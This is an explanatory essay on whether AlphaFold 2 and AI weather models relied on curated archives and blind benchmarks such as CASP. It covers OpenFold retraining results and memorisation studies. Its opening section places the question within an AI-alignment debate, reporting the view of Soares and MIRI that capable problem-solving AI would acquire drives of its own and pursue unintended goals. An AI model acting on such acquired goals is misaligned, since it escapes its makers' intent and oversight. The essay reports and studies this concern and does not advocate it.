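# Dependence of non-agentic AI breakthroughs in science on curated data and clear benchmarks

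## The claim that these breakthroughs needed ready-made data

AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. In 2020 its predictions came within about the width of an atom of the measured structures in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest that has tested such methods every two years since 1994. AI weather models, which learn from decades of atmospheric records, have since outdone earlier physics-based forecasts.

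A non-agentic system maps inputs to outputs without choosing actions to achieve a goal. AlphaFold 2, for example, takes a protein sequence and returns a predicted structure. An agent chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them based on what it observes.

The difference bears on a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, hold that sufficiently hard tasks require consequentialist cognition, which is reasoning that selects actions or plans by their expected effects on the world. If they are right, any AI able to do difficult science will pursue goals, possibly the wrong ones. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, treats long-horizon problem-solving and goal-oriented behaviour as essentially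 the same thing. In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, Richard Ngo found it plausible that people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do and are much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that his model of intelligence at the time would be contradicted if such hard problems turned out not to be, underneath, searches for inputs that earn a high score.

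AlphaFold is the usual counterexample to the broad idea that hard intellectual work needs an agent. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, which argues for building AI only as a tool, counts narrow systems for scientific prediction among those already superhuman at their tasks. In a talk summarised in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark placed AlphaFold among controllable tools, which have only one or two of the three properties of domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold 2 does not contradict MIRI's narrower statement, which concerns long horizons, because it predicts a structure in seconds.

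One objection to the counterexample is that people had done much of the work beforehand. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, raised it in *EP 327* of the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*, after Jim Rutt suggested that something well short of a superintelligence might solve the alignment problem as AlphaFold had solved folding. Soares answered that protein folding is "a very crisp problem where we have a ground truth". Developers can train a system on many proteins whose folds they know, and the next protein is much like the earlier ones, but they have no stock of solved alignment problems to train on. Soares thinks a system that solved such a problem would have to learn deep skills on easier tasks and apply them to the hard one, and expects it to acquire drives of its own along with those skills.

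Soares was talking about alignment, but the objection applies to science generally. AlphaFold 2 and the weather models had decades of curated measurements and a clear way of scoring the results. According to the objection, a problem without these requires an AI that plans and runs experiments.

### What people hand to a predictor

Suppose a chemist has measured the boiling points of 1,000 liquids and wants a program that estimates a liquid's boiling point from its molecular structure. The measurements are the ground truth, meaning the answers accepted as correct. The chemist sets 100 liquids aside and gives the program the other 900 as pairs, each a molecule with its boiling point. The program starts with arbitrary internal settings. It repeatedly estimates a boiling point, compares the estimate with the measurement, and adjusts its settings slightly to reduce the error. After many passes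 through the 900 pairs, its estimates come close to the measurements. This process, called supervised training, searches for the settings θ that minimize the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over the 900 pairs, where x is a molecule, y is its measured boiling point, f_θ(x) is the program's estimate, and L is the penalty for error.

A small sum on the 900 pairs proves little, because a program could score perfectly by memorising them and still be useless for anything else. So the chemist tests the program on the 100 held-out liquids. Suppose it guesses 80, 95 and 60 degrees for three of them, and the true boiling points are 78, 100 and 56. Its errors are 2, 5 and 4 degrees, a little under 4 on average, which is easy to understand. If other chemists use the same 100 liquids and the same average, they have a benchmark, meaning a fixed task and scoring method for comparing their methods.

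Held-out answers can still leak. An entrant may look them up, or a held-out liquid may be so similar to one in the training set that a good prediction shows less skill than it seems to. A blind test such as CASP prevents lookups, because the organisers collect the predictions before any entrant can know the answers.

If the chemist instead wants a non-toxic liquid that boils at 60 degrees, and lets software decide which compound a robot should make next, look at the result and decide again, that software is a simple agent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) draws a similar line. Ross King, who has built robots that run their own biology experiments, notes that a predictive model generally works on a problem that humans defined, with a fixed form of input and output, training data that humans selected and an external measure of success. It does not necessarily pick the question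 or design the decisive experiment.

Engineers speak of training a network to "optimise an objective", which can blur this distinction because it sounds like pursuing a goal. The objective is part of the training procedure, which adjusts θ, and the finished boiling-point program takes no action in the world to reduce its errors.

### Listgarten's three conditions

The most careful statement of the case for ready-made data comes from a computer scientist who works on biology and has no stake in the dispute over agents. Jennifer Listgarten of the University of California, Berkeley, was answering people who took AlphaFold 2 as a sign that AI was about to solve science at large. Listgarten (2023), in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT*, gave three reasons why protein structure prediction had been such a rare success:

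1. The problem is easy to define quantitatively. A sequence goes in, and a set of positions in space comes out.
2. Enough data already existed to train a complex supervised model for this narrow problem, and researchers had gathered them slowly and expensively over decades.
3. Proteins of known structure, held out of training, yield a score that is precise, that a human can interpret, and that more or less carries over to common uses.

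Listgarten wrote that very few problems in the sciences have all three, and that protein structure was arguably the only one in biology, "or possibly in all the sciences", that DeepMind could have tackled with such success. Many of the most interesting questions have not yet been formulated in a way that suits machine learning, a step that comes before any question of data.

A problem can be well defined even when there is no good way to score the answers. For example, "Predict how every atom of this protein moves over the next second" has a quantitative definition, but no laboratory can check the answer atom by atom. "Find a good solvent", by contrast, has no quantitative definition until somebody decides what "good" means.

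The second condition matters because the data is expensive to produce. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, begun in 1971, of experimentally determined structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Listgarten cites an estimate that replacing the whole archive would cost around 20 billion US dollars, at 100,000 dollars a structure. At that rate, replacing the structures used to train AlphaFold 2 would cost about 17 billion dollars.

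The archive is still tiny by internet standards. Listgarten compares it with LAION, an open collection of nearly six billion captioned images, which is about 35,000 times as large. Having enough data therefore depends on whether the examples cover the problem and whether each one comes with its answer, not on reaching a fixed number. ChemSpider, a public database, held 128 million chemical structures in late 2023, but a chemist who wants to predict boiling points can learn only from the compounds whose boiling points somebody has measured.

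The claim of uniqueness is defensible for biology, but the aside about all the sciences looks too strong, because weather forecasting meets the same three conditions: temperature, pressure and wind are numbers, the records go back decades, and every forecast can be checked within days. Weather forecasting is a second success that already had data and a clear way to score predictions, so it doesn't weaken the objection. Even structural biology meets the conditions only in part. In the version published in *Nature Biotechnology*, Listgarten points out that how proteins move, and how their surroundings alter them, remain open questions that will need yet more data.

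Genome sequencing is an obvious source of larger datasets. Listgarten reports that UniRef, a database of protein sequences, held about 250 million entries in May 2023, and that sequence databases added roughly 150 million in the ten years to 2022. No archive of protein structures grows nearly as fast. But a sequence is an input, and it helps most with questions that sequencing can answer directly, such as which genes are active in a cell. It helps much less when the answer is a shape, a binding strength or a patient's recovery. More sequences, however cheap, also don't give researchers a way to score predictions.

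### Hassabis's criteria

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, gives a list much like Listgarten's, with the important difference that a simulator can take the place of existing data. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) asks for a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function to optimise against, and "Either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". A simulator is a program that computes how a system behaves from its known rules, and it can generate examples that nobody has measured. In Go, the rules are enough to generate examples, and DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the game largely by playing against itself.

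Hassabis went over the criteria again with James Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), saying that a problem ideally offers both data and a simulator. The objective can be a game score or a physical quantity such as free energy, which a folded protein tends to minimise, instead of agreement with measured answers. Hassabis concluded that a lot of problems fit, and named fusion, weather, material design and mathematics. He said the roughly 150,000 known protein structures were "just about enough data".

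Listgarten says "very few" and Hassabis says "a lot", though they describe nearly the same conditions. The simulator explains part of the difference, but less than it might seem to, because Listgarten's scepticism about AI-generated data does not extend to simulations that add physics the model lacks. The rest arises because Listgarten asks where a supervised predictor could repeat AlphaFold 2's success, while Hassabis asks where any of DeepMind's methods might work, including some that are not predictors. AlphaGo, for example, chooses moves in order to win and responds to its opponent, so it is an agent within the game. The lecture's slide of scientific results includes both weather forecasting and the control of plasma in a fusion reactor, where the software acts on the machine moment by moment. Hassabis's longer list therefore cannot be used unchanged as a list of what non-agentic systems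 can do.

### Three claims in one objection

The objection sounds like a single thought, but it makes three claims, and they call for different evidence.

1. The archive claim: these systems could not have succeeded without a large stock of measurements that people had made in advance.
2. The scoring claim: they could not have succeeded without a clear, agreed measure of success.
3. The agent claim: where the archive or the score is missing, an AI agent must do the experimenting.

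A network that reached the same accuracy from a small fraction of the data, or from a simulator, would be evidence against the claim that these breakthroughs needed large existing archives. Comparable progress in a field that has never settled how to judge a prediction would be evidence against the claim that they needed clear scoring. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, strongly support the scoring claim, and regard CASP's clear formulation of the problem and consistent evaluation as the critical contribution behind AlphaFold.

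The agent claim does not follow from the other two. Even if both are true, it follows only that a problem without measurements needs measurements and a problem without a score needs a score, not that an agent has to supply them. The chemist with no boiling points can hire a technician to measure them for 1,000 liquids. Weather stations and satellites take their readings whether or not anybody has a hypothesis. Structural biologists filled the PDB over decades without help from any AI agent. Listgarten, who argues forcefully for the importance of data, concludes that scientists should do more laboratory experiments, with AI helping to decide what to measure. Channing and Ghosh write that problems without suitable data, metrics or simulators often need substantial investment in infrastructure and organisation first, and that kind of investment is a job for funders and institutions.

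One could reasonably object that the structural biologists were agents themselves. They chose their proteins and planned their experiments with an eye to results, so a good deal of consequentialist reasoning went into the archive before AlphaFold 2 was trained on it. This is true, and it seriously weakens AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to the claim that hard intellectual work requires consequentialist reasoning somewhere in the process, but not as a counterexample to the claim that people must build agentic AI to get such results.

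The objection supports the agent claim only if three further premises hold. First, useful measurements in the unsolved fields must depend on choosing each experiment in light of the last, so that no list drawn up in advance would do. Second, the choosing must take real planning. A rule such as "next, measure the liquid whose prediction is least certain" adapts to every result, so a program that follows it is an agent in a very thin sense, but the rule looks only one step ahead. Third, people advised by predictors must be too slow or too few to choose the experiments themselves. King's account of Adam, a robot that chose and ran experiments on yeast to decide between rival hypotheses, establishes that machines can do this kind of work, but not that only machines can.

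The archive and scoring claims rest on an inference that the famous successes needed data and a score because they had them. This inference is weak because DeepMind screens for both when it chooses a problem, as Hassabis told Manyika. A laboratory that works only where data and scores are plentiful will have them in all its successes, whether or not they were needed. To learn how much AlphaFold 2 depended on its archive, somebody has to retrain the network without part of the archive.

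## What AlphaFold 2 learned from, and how much of it was needed

When researchers retrained AlphaFold 2's network on small parts of the PDB, it lost far less accuracy than the archive's price would suggest. But they reduced only the PDB, which supplied measured structures. AlphaFold 2 also learned from sequence databases, which supplied each protein's evolutionary relatives. These databases are thousands of times larger than the PDB and contain no structures.

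### Structures and sequences

The PDB took decades to reach a size that suited machine learning. It held 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (Berman and Burley, 2025). Depositing a structure was voluntary at first. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually required researchers to deposit the structures they published. The archive's curators check each new entry for errors in its geometry and chemistry, compare its sequence with sequence databases and standardise the names of its atoms. Since 2008 crystallographers have also had to deposit the X-ray data behind each structure, so that curators can compare the atoms with the measurements. Curation costs about 420 dollars per structure, less than 1% of the cost of determining even an easy one.

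The estimated cost of replacing the archive is based on an assumed average of 100,000 dollars a structure. RCSB PDB (2016), the archive's American data centre, put the cost of a structure at between 50,000 and more than 250,000 dollars. A 2014 paper, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, used about 70,000 dollars, the cost in laboratories that determine structures in bulk. The total could easily be off by a factor of two, but it would still be in the billions of dollars.

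DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures released up to the end of April 2018. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) counts about 132,000 unique structures, fewer than the 170,000 usually quoted. The lower count reduces the estimated cost of replacing them from 17 billion dollars to about 13 billion.

Protein sequences are much easier to obtain than structures, because machines read DNA quickly and a protein's sequence can be worked out from its gene. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) used several collections of sequences. One contains 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families, or about 17,000 sequences for every structure in the training set. Many of these sequences come from DNA that researchers had extracted in bulk from soil and seawater.

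### What correlated mutations reveal

A protein's sequence can still carry information about its shape when its structure hasn't been determined. Suppose positions 12 and 87 of a protein are far apart along the chain but touch once it has folded. Position 12 holds lysine, a positively charged amino acid, and position 87 holds glutamate, a negatively charged one, so the two attract each other. If a mutation replaces the lysine with a second glutamate, the two negative charges repel each other and the protein becomes less stable. Organisms that inherit this mutation do better if another mutation puts a lysine at position 87.

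Suppose 1,000 relatives of this protein from different species are lined up position by position in a sequence alignment. About 500 have lysine at position 12 and glutamate at position 87, and about 500 have the reverse. If the two positions varied independently, a quarter of the sequences, or 250, would have lysine at both, but hardly any do. The general method is to compare how often amino acids a and b occur together at positions i and j, f_ij(a,b), with the frequency expected by chance, f_i(a)·f_j(b). A large difference suggests that the positions touch. Biologists call this joint variation coevolution.

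Real alignments are harder to read because if position 12 touches 87 and 87 touches 140, then 12 and 140 will also vary together, even if they are far apart. Couteiral (2026), in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, recounts that the basic idea was proposed in 1994 but took off only in the 2010s, with statistical methods that could separate direct contacts from indirect ones. Even a few reliable contacts between distant parts of the chain rule out most possible folds. The early methods of this kind made no use of measured structures, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, so a rough outline of the shape was already in the alignment.

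### One protein's path through the network

For a protein of 100 amino acids, or residues, with 500 known relatives, standard search programs find the relatives and line them up in a table of about 500 rows and 100 columns. AlphaFold 2 sets up a second table, called the pair representation, with 100 rows and 100 columns, one cell for each pair of residues. Each cell comes to hold the network's estimates of how the two residues lie relative to each other. If the PDB contains structures of related proteins, the network can also take a few of those structures, called templates, as input.

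The two tables then pass through 48 blocks of a component called the Evoformer. Each block compares the columns of the alignment and adds the results to the pair table, so a correlation between columns 12 and 87 changes the cell for that pair. The block also makes the pair table more consistent with itself. If residue 12 is close to 87 and 87 is close to 140, then 12 cannot be very far from 140, so the network updates each pair using the pairs that its two residues form with every other residue. The updated pair table then influences how the next block processes the alignment.

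A second component, the structure module, turns this into coordinates. It treats the 100 residues as separate rigid pieces that start at the same point, facing the same way, and moves and rotates them over several rounds until they form a folded chain. The network sends the result back through the whole process a few times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. It also estimates how accurate its prediction is at each residue.

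During training, the program compares the predicted structure with the measured one by aligning each predicted residue with its measured counterpart and recording how far every atom then lies from its measured position. The main part of the loss is the average of min(|x_ij − x*_ij|, c) over all residues i and atoms j. Here x_ij and x*_ij are the predicted and measured positions of atom j relative to the position and orientation of residue i, and c is a cap that stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average. Training reduces this number, as in the boiling-point example.

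AlphaFold 2 also learned from a task that required no extra measurements. The training program blanks out random letters in the alignment, and the network has to fill them in. To do this well, it must learn how the positions vary together.

### Training on its own predictions

DeepMind also used the sequence databases to enlarge the set of structures, by a method called self-distillation. It first trained a network mainly on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 protein sequences, most of which had no measured structure. It then discarded the low-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of the training examples from the remaining predictions and one quarter from the PDB.

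A network can improve by training on an earlier network's predictions, partly because the second network has a harder task. It receives only a fragment of each protein and a thinned-out alignment, and must reproduce the structure that the first network predicted from the full alignment. It also trains on many more kinds of real sequence than the PDB covers. Jumper and colleagues report that adding these predictions to the training data considerably improved accuracy, though training on the PDB alone already gave high accuracy.

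Most of the examples that the final network saw were therefore predictions rather than measurements. This is weaker evidence against the archive claim than it seems, because self-distillation took those predictions from a first network that could not have made useful ones without the measured structures.

John Jumper led the AlphaFold team and shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis. In his Nobel lecture slides, Jumper (2024) asks which parts mattered and answers "All of it", above a list that includes data engineering, recycling and environmental DNA.

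### Retraining on a fraction of the structures

DeepMind released the finished AlphaFold 2 but not the code for training it. Ahdritz and colleagues wrote a trainable copy called OpenFold, confirmed that it matched the original's accuracy, and then trained it repeatedly on less data. They wanted to know whether the same design could work for other molecules, such as RNA, that have far fewer known structures.

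They drew random subsets of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 protein chains (a chain is one continuous string of amino acids) and trained a new network on each. They left out self-distillation, which trains on predicted structures, because the network that made those predictions had been trained on the whole archive, and its predictions would have reintroduced information missing from the subsets. They tested the networks on nearly 200 newly released structures from CAMEO, an online service that continually evaluates prediction methods.

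Their score, lDDT-Cα, measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby residues. For each residue, it uses the distances from the alpha carbon, the backbone atom that carries the side chain, to every other alpha carbon within 15 ångströms in the measured structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The residue's score is the fraction of those distances that the prediction gets right, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If a residue has 20 neighbours and the prediction gets 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances right at the four tolerances, it scores (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 1.00)/4, or about 0.78. The protein's score is the average over its residues, and 1 is perfect.

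With 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the training set, the network passed 0.81 after 7,000 training steps. With all the data, it peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. Accuracy fell gradually with smaller subsets, but even the network trained on 1,000 chains reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 when it won CASP in 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design made AlphaFold 2 about 100 times as data-efficient as its predecessor.

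Jumper has drawn the same conclusion. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025) lists, as a main point of an interview with him, that AlphaFold 2 beat its predecessor with 1% of the available data. In a 2026 interview summarised by VoiceRank, Jumper disputes the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more computing power always overtake human insight. He argues that human hypotheses still matter where data are finite.

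The comparison with 2018 is loose because the two scores come from different sets of proteins. Ahdritz and colleagues also stopped these runs early, when accuracy had roughly levelled off. An OpenFold network with full training and all the data scores about 0.90 on the same CAMEO proteins. Nobody knows how close to 0.90 the network with 10,000 chains would have come with full training. Its score of 0.64 is far below the near-experimental accuracy that was the breakthrough of 2020.

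A random subset of the archive still contains most kinds of fold. To find out how much this variety mattered, Ahdritz and colleagues also removed entire categories of structure. They used CATH, which sorts parts of proteins into four broad classes, then 42 architectures, then 1,385 topologies. In one experiment they kept only a small share of the topologies. In another they kept only proteins made mainly of helices, where the chain coils like a spring, or only those made mainly of sheets, where stretches of the chain lie side by side. They then scored the resulting networks on the CAMEO proteins.

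| Structures used for training | Number of chains | Mean lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 10,000 | above 0.81 |
| Random subset | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10% of topologies | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of topologies | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mainly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mainly sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

Variety evidently matters more than quantity. The network trained on 15,400 helical chains did clearly worse than the one trained on 10,000 mixed chains, and 2,000 chains from a few topologies did worse than 1,000 chosen at random. Even so, the restricted networks did surprisingly well. On proteins that contain both helices and sheets, the helix-trained and sheet-trained networks both scored above 0.7. When Ahdritz and colleagues gave the helix-trained network a human protein made almost entirely of sheets, it failed to form the sheets properly and added a small helix that does not exist. In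 a mostly helical protein from rice, however, it placed even the few sheet regions roughly where they belonged. The researchers infer that the network learns mostly from local patterns that link alignments to shapes, not from whole folds. They acknowledge that the helical set contained a small number of sheets, so the network had some examples to learn from.

This experiment refutes the strong version of the archive claim, that AlphaFold 2 needed nearly the entire PDB. At $100,000 a structure, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion and 1,000 would cost $100 million, which a single large research programme could afford.

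This doesn't mean DeepMind could have built AlphaFold 2 in 1999, when the PDB first held 10,000 structures. Far fewer sequences were available, and a random sample of the 2018 archive includes kinds of protein that biologists have first measured since then. Jumper and colleagues also developed the design, including the Evoformer, by seeing what worked when they trained on the full PDB and tested on thousands of further structures. Finding the same design with only 1,000 structures would have been much harder than reusing it.

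Every one of these networks, including the one trained on 1,000 chains, still had the full alignments. Ahdritz and colleagues write that AlphaFold 2 learns to predict a structure from an alignment rather than from a sequence, and that nobody has demonstrated that the design works for problems without a coevolutionary signal.

### How much of the work evolution's record did

Jumper and colleagues tested how worse alignments affect accuracy by rerunning the proteins from the 2020 CASP with fewer sequence databases. Leaving out either of two large collections rich in environmental DNA lowered the score by less than 1 point on GDT, the 100-point scale that CASP uses. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points on average. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points because the remaining databases contained too few related sequences. More generally, accuracy drops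 sharply once an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find a protein's rough shape, but can then refine that shape into an accurate one without relying much on the alignment.

Couteiral, a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, goes further and argues that the network "has largely learned protein genealogy" and not the physics of molecules. He still calls AlphaFold 2 the greatest scientific advance he has witnessed. As evidence for his argument, he points to the modest gains since AlphaFold 2, even though the PDB has grown from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to 240,000 and investors have put billions into successor models. Computing power isn't the obstacle either, since he estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000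 at 2026 prices. He thinks the later models struggle because evolution has left little or no record of what they are meant to predict, such as how drugs bind to proteins.

Couteiral himself raises a difficulty for this argument. AlphaFold 2 proved extremely useful for proteins that people designed on a computer, which have no evolutionary history. Designers use it to check whether a proposed sequence will fold as intended, and he reports that their success rate rose roughly tenfold within months. Antibodies pose a similar problem because immune cells produce them by shuffling gene segments and mutating them rapidly, which leaves no long record of compensating mutations. Yet the confidence score of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, correctly ranks an antibody design that worked above one that failed about 86% of the time.

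Couteiral argues that predicting a structure involves searching through an enormous number of possible folds and scoring the candidates. Coevolution makes the search manageable. Designed proteins need little searching because designers choose simple, regular folds, and in antibodies usually only a few loops are uncertain. That leaves the scoring, which the network can do without related sequences.

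This account is convincing, but it gives the PDB a bigger role than his main claim suggests. If the network can score a protein that has no relatives, it must have learned to do so largely from measured structures. The OpenFold experiment cannot show how many structures that takes because, as Ahdritz and colleagues note, networks trained as briefly as theirs do not learn the rough approximation of physical energy that the fully trained network has. A network may need only 10,000 structures to learn to use alignments, but many more to learn to judge a novel design.

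The evolutionary record alone does not explain the jump in accuracy between 2018 and 2020. The first AlphaFold and its main competitors also worked from alignments, and none came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. For most natural proteins, accurate prediction required both the record and a network that could make full use of it.

Some newer systems do without alignments. Meta's ESMFold instead uses a language model that has learned the statistics of protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns those of text. It still depends on evolutionary information, which the language model learned during training. *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules*, a 2026 review, therefore describes both kinds of system as relying on evolutionary information, and accurate prediction without it as an unsolved problem.

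### Structures that the network has memorised

A network could also do well by storing structures from its training set and recalling them when it sees a similar sequence. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested this in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), using 92 proteins that switch between two quite different shapes. Both shapes of all 92 were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two methods designed to produce more varied results, and found both shapes for 32 of the proteins (35%). For seven proteins outside the training data, they made about 280,000 more predictions and found both shapes for one, the protein whose switching region most resembled that of a known example.

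In their most telling test, they gave the network only the sequence of one end of RfaH, a bacterial protein, with no alignment of related sequences and no recycling, so it had no coevolution to work from. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices. This segment has that shape in one of the PDB's structures of the whole protein, but laboratory experiments show that it folds into sheets on its own. The most likely explanation is that the network had memorised the helical structure.

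Memorisation cannot fully explain the results even for these proteins, because a network that only looked up stored structures should have found both shapes for far more than 32 of the 92. It explains even less of AlphaFold 2's success with ordinary proteins. The OpenFold network trained on almost no sheets could not have memorised the structures of proteins full of them, and Jumper and colleagues report high accuracy for proteins with no similar known structure. Memorisation seems to matter most where the alignment is uninformative or supports more than one structure.

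A related weakness appears when a sequence is deliberately altered. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) took 200 proteins and replaced between 5% and 70% of their residues with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average, although many real proteins would have lost their structure. Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on memorised templates. But the effect was just as strong for proteins with no close relative in the training set, which simple recall does not easily explain. The alignment could also explain the effect, because a sequence that keeps 60% of its residues will still match most of its old relatives, which all point to the old shape. ESMFold, which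 uses no alignment, changed its predictions much more readily. Feldman and colleagues did not measure any of the altered proteins, so they cannot say whether ESMFold's new predictions were right.

In *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?*, George Makhatadze, a biologist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, explains that a miscommunication led his laboratory to produce a version of a protein called U1A with four unintended substitutions, each introducing an amino acid that can carry an electric charge. Measurements showed that the altered protein had at least twice as much helix as the original and clumped together in threes. AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and two similar tools all predicted a structure almost identical to the original, with differences of less than 1 ångström along the backbone. They also placed two of the new residues deep in the protein's oily core,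 where charged groups rarely sit because they are far more stable in contact with water.

Makhatadze then tested thousands of altered sequences of U1A and two other proteins, and repeatedly found the same error. One of the other two, Top7, was designed from scratch and has no natural relatives, so misleading alignments cannot explain the error there. Memorization of its published structure is a plausible cause. When he ran short physical simulations starting from the predicted structures, the charged residues quickly moved out towards the water. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. According to the university's account (RPI, 2026), every tool overestimated its own accuracy, and Makhatadze said there "isn't enough of the right kind of data in the model yet".

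The PDB has little of that kind of data because biologists mostly measured natural proteins, and a protein that unfolds or clumps after a mutation rarely forms the crystals that most of the measurements required. David Wych, who has worked on simulations of protein crystals, adds in *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem* that most entries describe proteins frozen to about −175 °C and show one fixed shape, whereas proteins in the body are warm and constantly moving. He doubts that drug companies' private collections would help much, since they contain the same kind of data. The OpenFold results partly support his view, since the network gained little from the last 90% of its structures but lost a good deal when whole categories were missing. To correct the errors that Makhatadze found, laboratories would probably have to measure large numbers of damaged and altered proteins, including many that do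 not fold at all.

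## How blind scoring worked in protein structure prediction

CASP is the main evidence for the claim that AlphaFold 2 could not have succeeded without a clear, agreed measure of success. But CASP had been running for 26 years when AlphaFold 2 won, and for much of that time the best scores on hard proteins barely improved, so a contest was clearly not enough. Whether one was necessary is harder to settle, because developers can also score predictions against the PDB without entering a contest.

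### One round of CASP

Each round starts with structural biologists who have almost finished measuring a protein's structure. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains that they send the organisers details of the protein before its structure becomes public. CASP requires them to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conferences and public PDB entries until the predictions are in, but they can deposit the structure in the PDB straight away and have it held back, currently for eight weeks. In return, the organisers invite them to co-author papers in a special issue of a journal.

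The organisers then publish the protein's sequence, and research groups submit predicted structures. Since 2024 the organisers have initially withheld the number of copies of each protein in a complex, because a biologist studying a new complex may not know it either. They reveal the number in a second stage, in which automated servers typically have three days to respond.

Independent experts, called assessors, compare the predictions with the measured structures. Under the rules for CASP's seventeenth round (CASP, 2026), assessors cannot enter the part of the contest they judge, and entrants may not contact them. Assessors can introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those from the previous round, so that nobody mistakes a change in the scoring for progress. Entrants who don't describe their methods in an abstract cannot speak at the closing conference.

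The 2024 round, CASP16, drew more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets from 110 groups in 22 countries, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). The targets' structures came from 56 laboratories. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that American groups suggested 46 of the 103 structures put forward.

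CASP costs far less than the PDB. The US National Institutes of Health gave its centre at the University of California, Davis, 638,990 dollars for 2024, according to NIH RePORTER's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Measuring the 1,300 targets of the first sixteen rounds would have cost about 130 million dollars, at 100,000 dollars each, but CASP got them from laboratories that wanted the structures anyway. The listed period of the grant ended on 31 May 2025, but CASP17 went ahead in 2026, with targets released from late April and a conference in Rome scheduled for 30 November. Its website still lists the National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor.

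### The GDT_TS score

CASP's standard score for a single protein is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within a set distance of their true positions, as UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* describes. It does so for four distances and takes the mean:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

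P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If a prediction places 60% of the residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98)/4, or 82.

With the four cutoffs, a mostly correct prediction still scores well. If a predictor places 90 of a protein's 100 residues perfectly but puts a loose tail of 10 residues 30 ångströms from its true position, the GDT_TS is 90. The root-mean-square error, a common alternative, squares each distance before averaging, so the tail raises it to √(10 × 30²/100), or about 9.5 ångströms. A useless prediction with every residue 9.5 ångströms out of place would have the same root-mean-square error but a far lower GDT_TS.

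Chen explains in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that a GDT_TS score in the 20s or 30s means the prediction looks nothing like the protein. Above about 90, the remaining differences are often no larger than the uncertainty of the measurement. But GDT_TS considers only alpha carbons, so a high score does not guarantee that the side chains point the right way, which matters a great deal in drug design.

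### Scores from 1994 to 2026

Kryshtafovych and colleagues recall that the early assessments focused on whether the methods were useful at all. The methods worked well when the PDB held the structure of a related protein, with perhaps 25 to 30% of its amino acids identical, because entrants could copy that structure and adjust it. For targets without such a relative, entrants had to search for the lowest-energy shape using crude energy formulas, and Couteiral writes that they rarely succeeded. The best scores on these hard targets generally stayed between the 30s and the 50s until 2020.

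The first AlphaFold reached the top of that range in 2018. According to Couteiral, it improved prediction without templates more in one round than the field had in a decade. The organisers say that 2018 was also the first year in which predictors got the fold right for most proteins. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, calculated that the average GDT_TS might reach about 85 in two more rounds if the trend continued, but he saw no real reason to expect that without new ideas.

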